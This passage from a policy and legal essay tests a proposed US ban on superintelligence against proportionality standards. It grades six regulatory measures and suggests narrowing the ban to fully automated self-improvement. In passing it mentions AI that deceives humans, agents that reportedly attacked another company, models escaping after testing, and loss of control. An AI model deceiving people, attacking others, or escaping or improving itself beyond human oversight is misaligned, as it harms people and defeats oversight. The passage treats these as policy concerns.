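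Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician, argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that slowing down is not enough. He imagines someone driving through thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. The driver should stop, in his view, because even slowing to 50 would not make the drive safe, and he thinks Amodei's 14-day wait is more like slowing to 85. But the comparison leaves out the harm that stopping could do, and the choice would be harder if the driver were taking a dying passenger to hospital.

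Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work can make the risks "very small". The same objection applies to any regulator who relies on testing. If the government has chosen a high level of protection, an assurance that testers will do their best may not be enough.

Some people who build AI support the bill. According to Cappelletti, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Such statements help show that some people inside the industry share the concern, but they are opinions, as are the expert surveys.

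### Why a ban might be excessive

Opponents can point out that no US federal law requires outside testing or licensing of frontier models, so nobody knows how well those measures would work. That is a good political argument but weaker in court, because the necessity step does not require a government to try each milder measure first. In the beef case, the Court of Justice upheld the export ban although the Commission had not tried the farmers' scheme for certifying healthy herds.

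The bill's wording is a more serious problem. A precursor trait is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, which might cause a catastrophe, so the prohibition applies two uncertain steps before any harm. Reason notes that the bill's sponsors say current models can automate research to build smarter AI. By that description, the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The capacity to deceive humans is also a very broad trait, since it includes the ability to bluff well at poker.

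The penalties make this vagueness worse. Reason points out that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and the prohibition covers possessing or funding a system as well as developing it. Article 49 of the EU Charter requires the law to define criminal offences in advance and forbids penalties disproportionate to the offence. A researcher who keeps a deceptive model to study deception would need a clear exemption.

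The third objection is that people would lose AI's benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei profits from AI, and his forecast is as hard to verify as forecasts of extinction. But a court that accepted uncertain evidence of the danger would have to consider uncertain evidence of the benefits too. In his later essay, he adds that a pause would be "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

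In reply to the last point, Lifland says he would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan is easier to defend as proportionate than a permanent ban, because it specifies what would make the government change course.

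Even some people who favour strong regulation reject the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, and an AI agency. But he says in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

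Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. As a different kind of alternative, they suggest a broad set of defences against AI risks, and consider resilience the most neglected of them. For biological attacks, resilience could mean checking orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks earlier and making vaccines faster. These measures would also help against models that people have already downloaded or that foreign companies train, which a domestic ban cannot reach.

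Resilience is therefore a strong alternative to a ban where the danger is misuse. It is less convincing against a permanent loss of control, since a system capable of overpowering governments might also defeat their defences. The view that society changes slowly may be right about hospitals and offices, but OpenAI's agents attacked another company without needing anyone to adopt them first.

### Grades for the six measures

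The grades in the table are for the version of each measure that seems easiest to defend, except for the ban, where the grade is for the version Sanders and Casar propose.

| Measure | Suitable? | Would a milder measure protect equally well? | Do the burdens fit the aim? | Evidence of risk needed | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes | No; companies can hide incidents under a voluntary scheme | Yes, if sensitive details stay confidential | A credible scientific concern | Pass |
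| Mandatory risk assessment | Yes | No; companies can disclose only what they know | Yes, for significant new models | Slightly more than for disclosure | Pass |
| Outside testing | Yes | Probably not; companies' own checks miss dangers | Yes, with lighter rules for small companies | Signs that self-assessment fails | Probably pass |
| Licensing of release | Yes | Perhaps a notice period with a power to block | Yes, for models with known dangerous capabilities | Test results showing such a capability | Probably pass if narrow |
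| Timed pause | Only if it gains useful time | Perhaps stricter isolation, or a limit on using new models for AI research | Depends on length and on what researchers would learn | A specific danger that research could clarify | Uncertain |
| Training ban | Probably, unless training moves to less careful developers | Probably, at a moderate level of protection | Doubtful, because of its breadth and the lost benefits | Strong evidence that the other measures leave too much risk | Probably fail |

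The verdict "probably fail" is tentative because EU judges rarely find a precautionary ban disproportionate. The ban would be easier to challenge on its scientific basis, vague offences and effect on research than on its severity.

### Three chosen levels of protection

Whether a ban passes also depends on how much risk the government has chosen to tolerate. Nobody can measure the chance of AI catastrophe over the next decade, but suppose for illustration that it is 2% if the government does nothing, 0.5% with the five milder measures together, and 0.2% with those measures and a ban. Some risk would remain even with a ban because of existing models and foreign developers.

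If the government tolerates a risk of 1%, the milder measures are enough. The ban is unnecessary, even though it would make people safer.

If the government tolerates a risk of only 0.3%, only the ban reduces the risk enough, so it passes the necessity step. The dispute then moves to balancing, where the government must justify giving up the benefits of new models to reduce the risk by a further 0.3 percentage points. Under limited review, a well-drafted ban would have a good chance of being upheld.

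If the government tolerates only a 0.01% risk, even the ban leaves 20 times the tolerated risk. The ban could still pass the first two steps, because it reduces the risk and no milder measure would reduce it as much. But the Court of Justice has held, in reviewing national restrictions, that a measure is suitable only if it pursues its aim consistently and systematically. A challenger could argue that a government that tolerated so little risk would also restrict existing models and press for an international agreement.

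A stricter level of protection therefore helps the government at the necessity step, but it also commits the government to doing more elsewhere.

### Turning a fail into a pass

An impact assessment would be the easiest improvement. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes a similar exercise for the most severe AI risks. That would help officials describe the consequences of not acting. They would also have to estimate the ban's downsides, including delayed medicines, to avoid the mistake that made the Commission lose the fipronil case. An assessment would not save a clearly excessive ban, but it would remove one of the most likely grounds for annulment.

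A review date would answer the objection that the ban ignores new evidence. Sanders's draft bill on data centres quotes a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". The first condition fits the idea that precautionary measures last as long as the science is incomplete, but the second does not, because the public might oppose a safe technology for other reasons. A legislature could instead require an annual review, pay for the necessary research, and keep the ban in force until it had considered the results. The ban would then not lapse because of political deadlock.

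Narrowing the scope would probably help most. In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Amodei describes an extreme version in which models build their own successors without any human intervention or understanding. He says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try. A ban on that practice would leave companies free to train models in the ordinary way and sell them, so people would lose far less. It would also target the danger more directly than a ban on every system with a precursor trait.

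Lawmakers would still have to define "fully automated." If the law required only some human involvement, a company could have an employee approve each new model without understanding it. Officials might have to require that the person approving a model be able to explain what had changed and have the time and authority to refuse. With such a definition and a yearly review, a ban on fully automated self-improvement would probably pass a proportionality test.

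A broader ban would be easier to justify if compulsory testing and security requirements had been tried and had failed. The failure of voluntary promises shows only that governments should make testing compulsory. Stronger evidence would be a model that passed demanding outside tests and then escaped, or repeated thefts from companies that had met every security requirement. Because the feared harm is irreversible, a government could act on near misses like these without waiting for a catastrophe.
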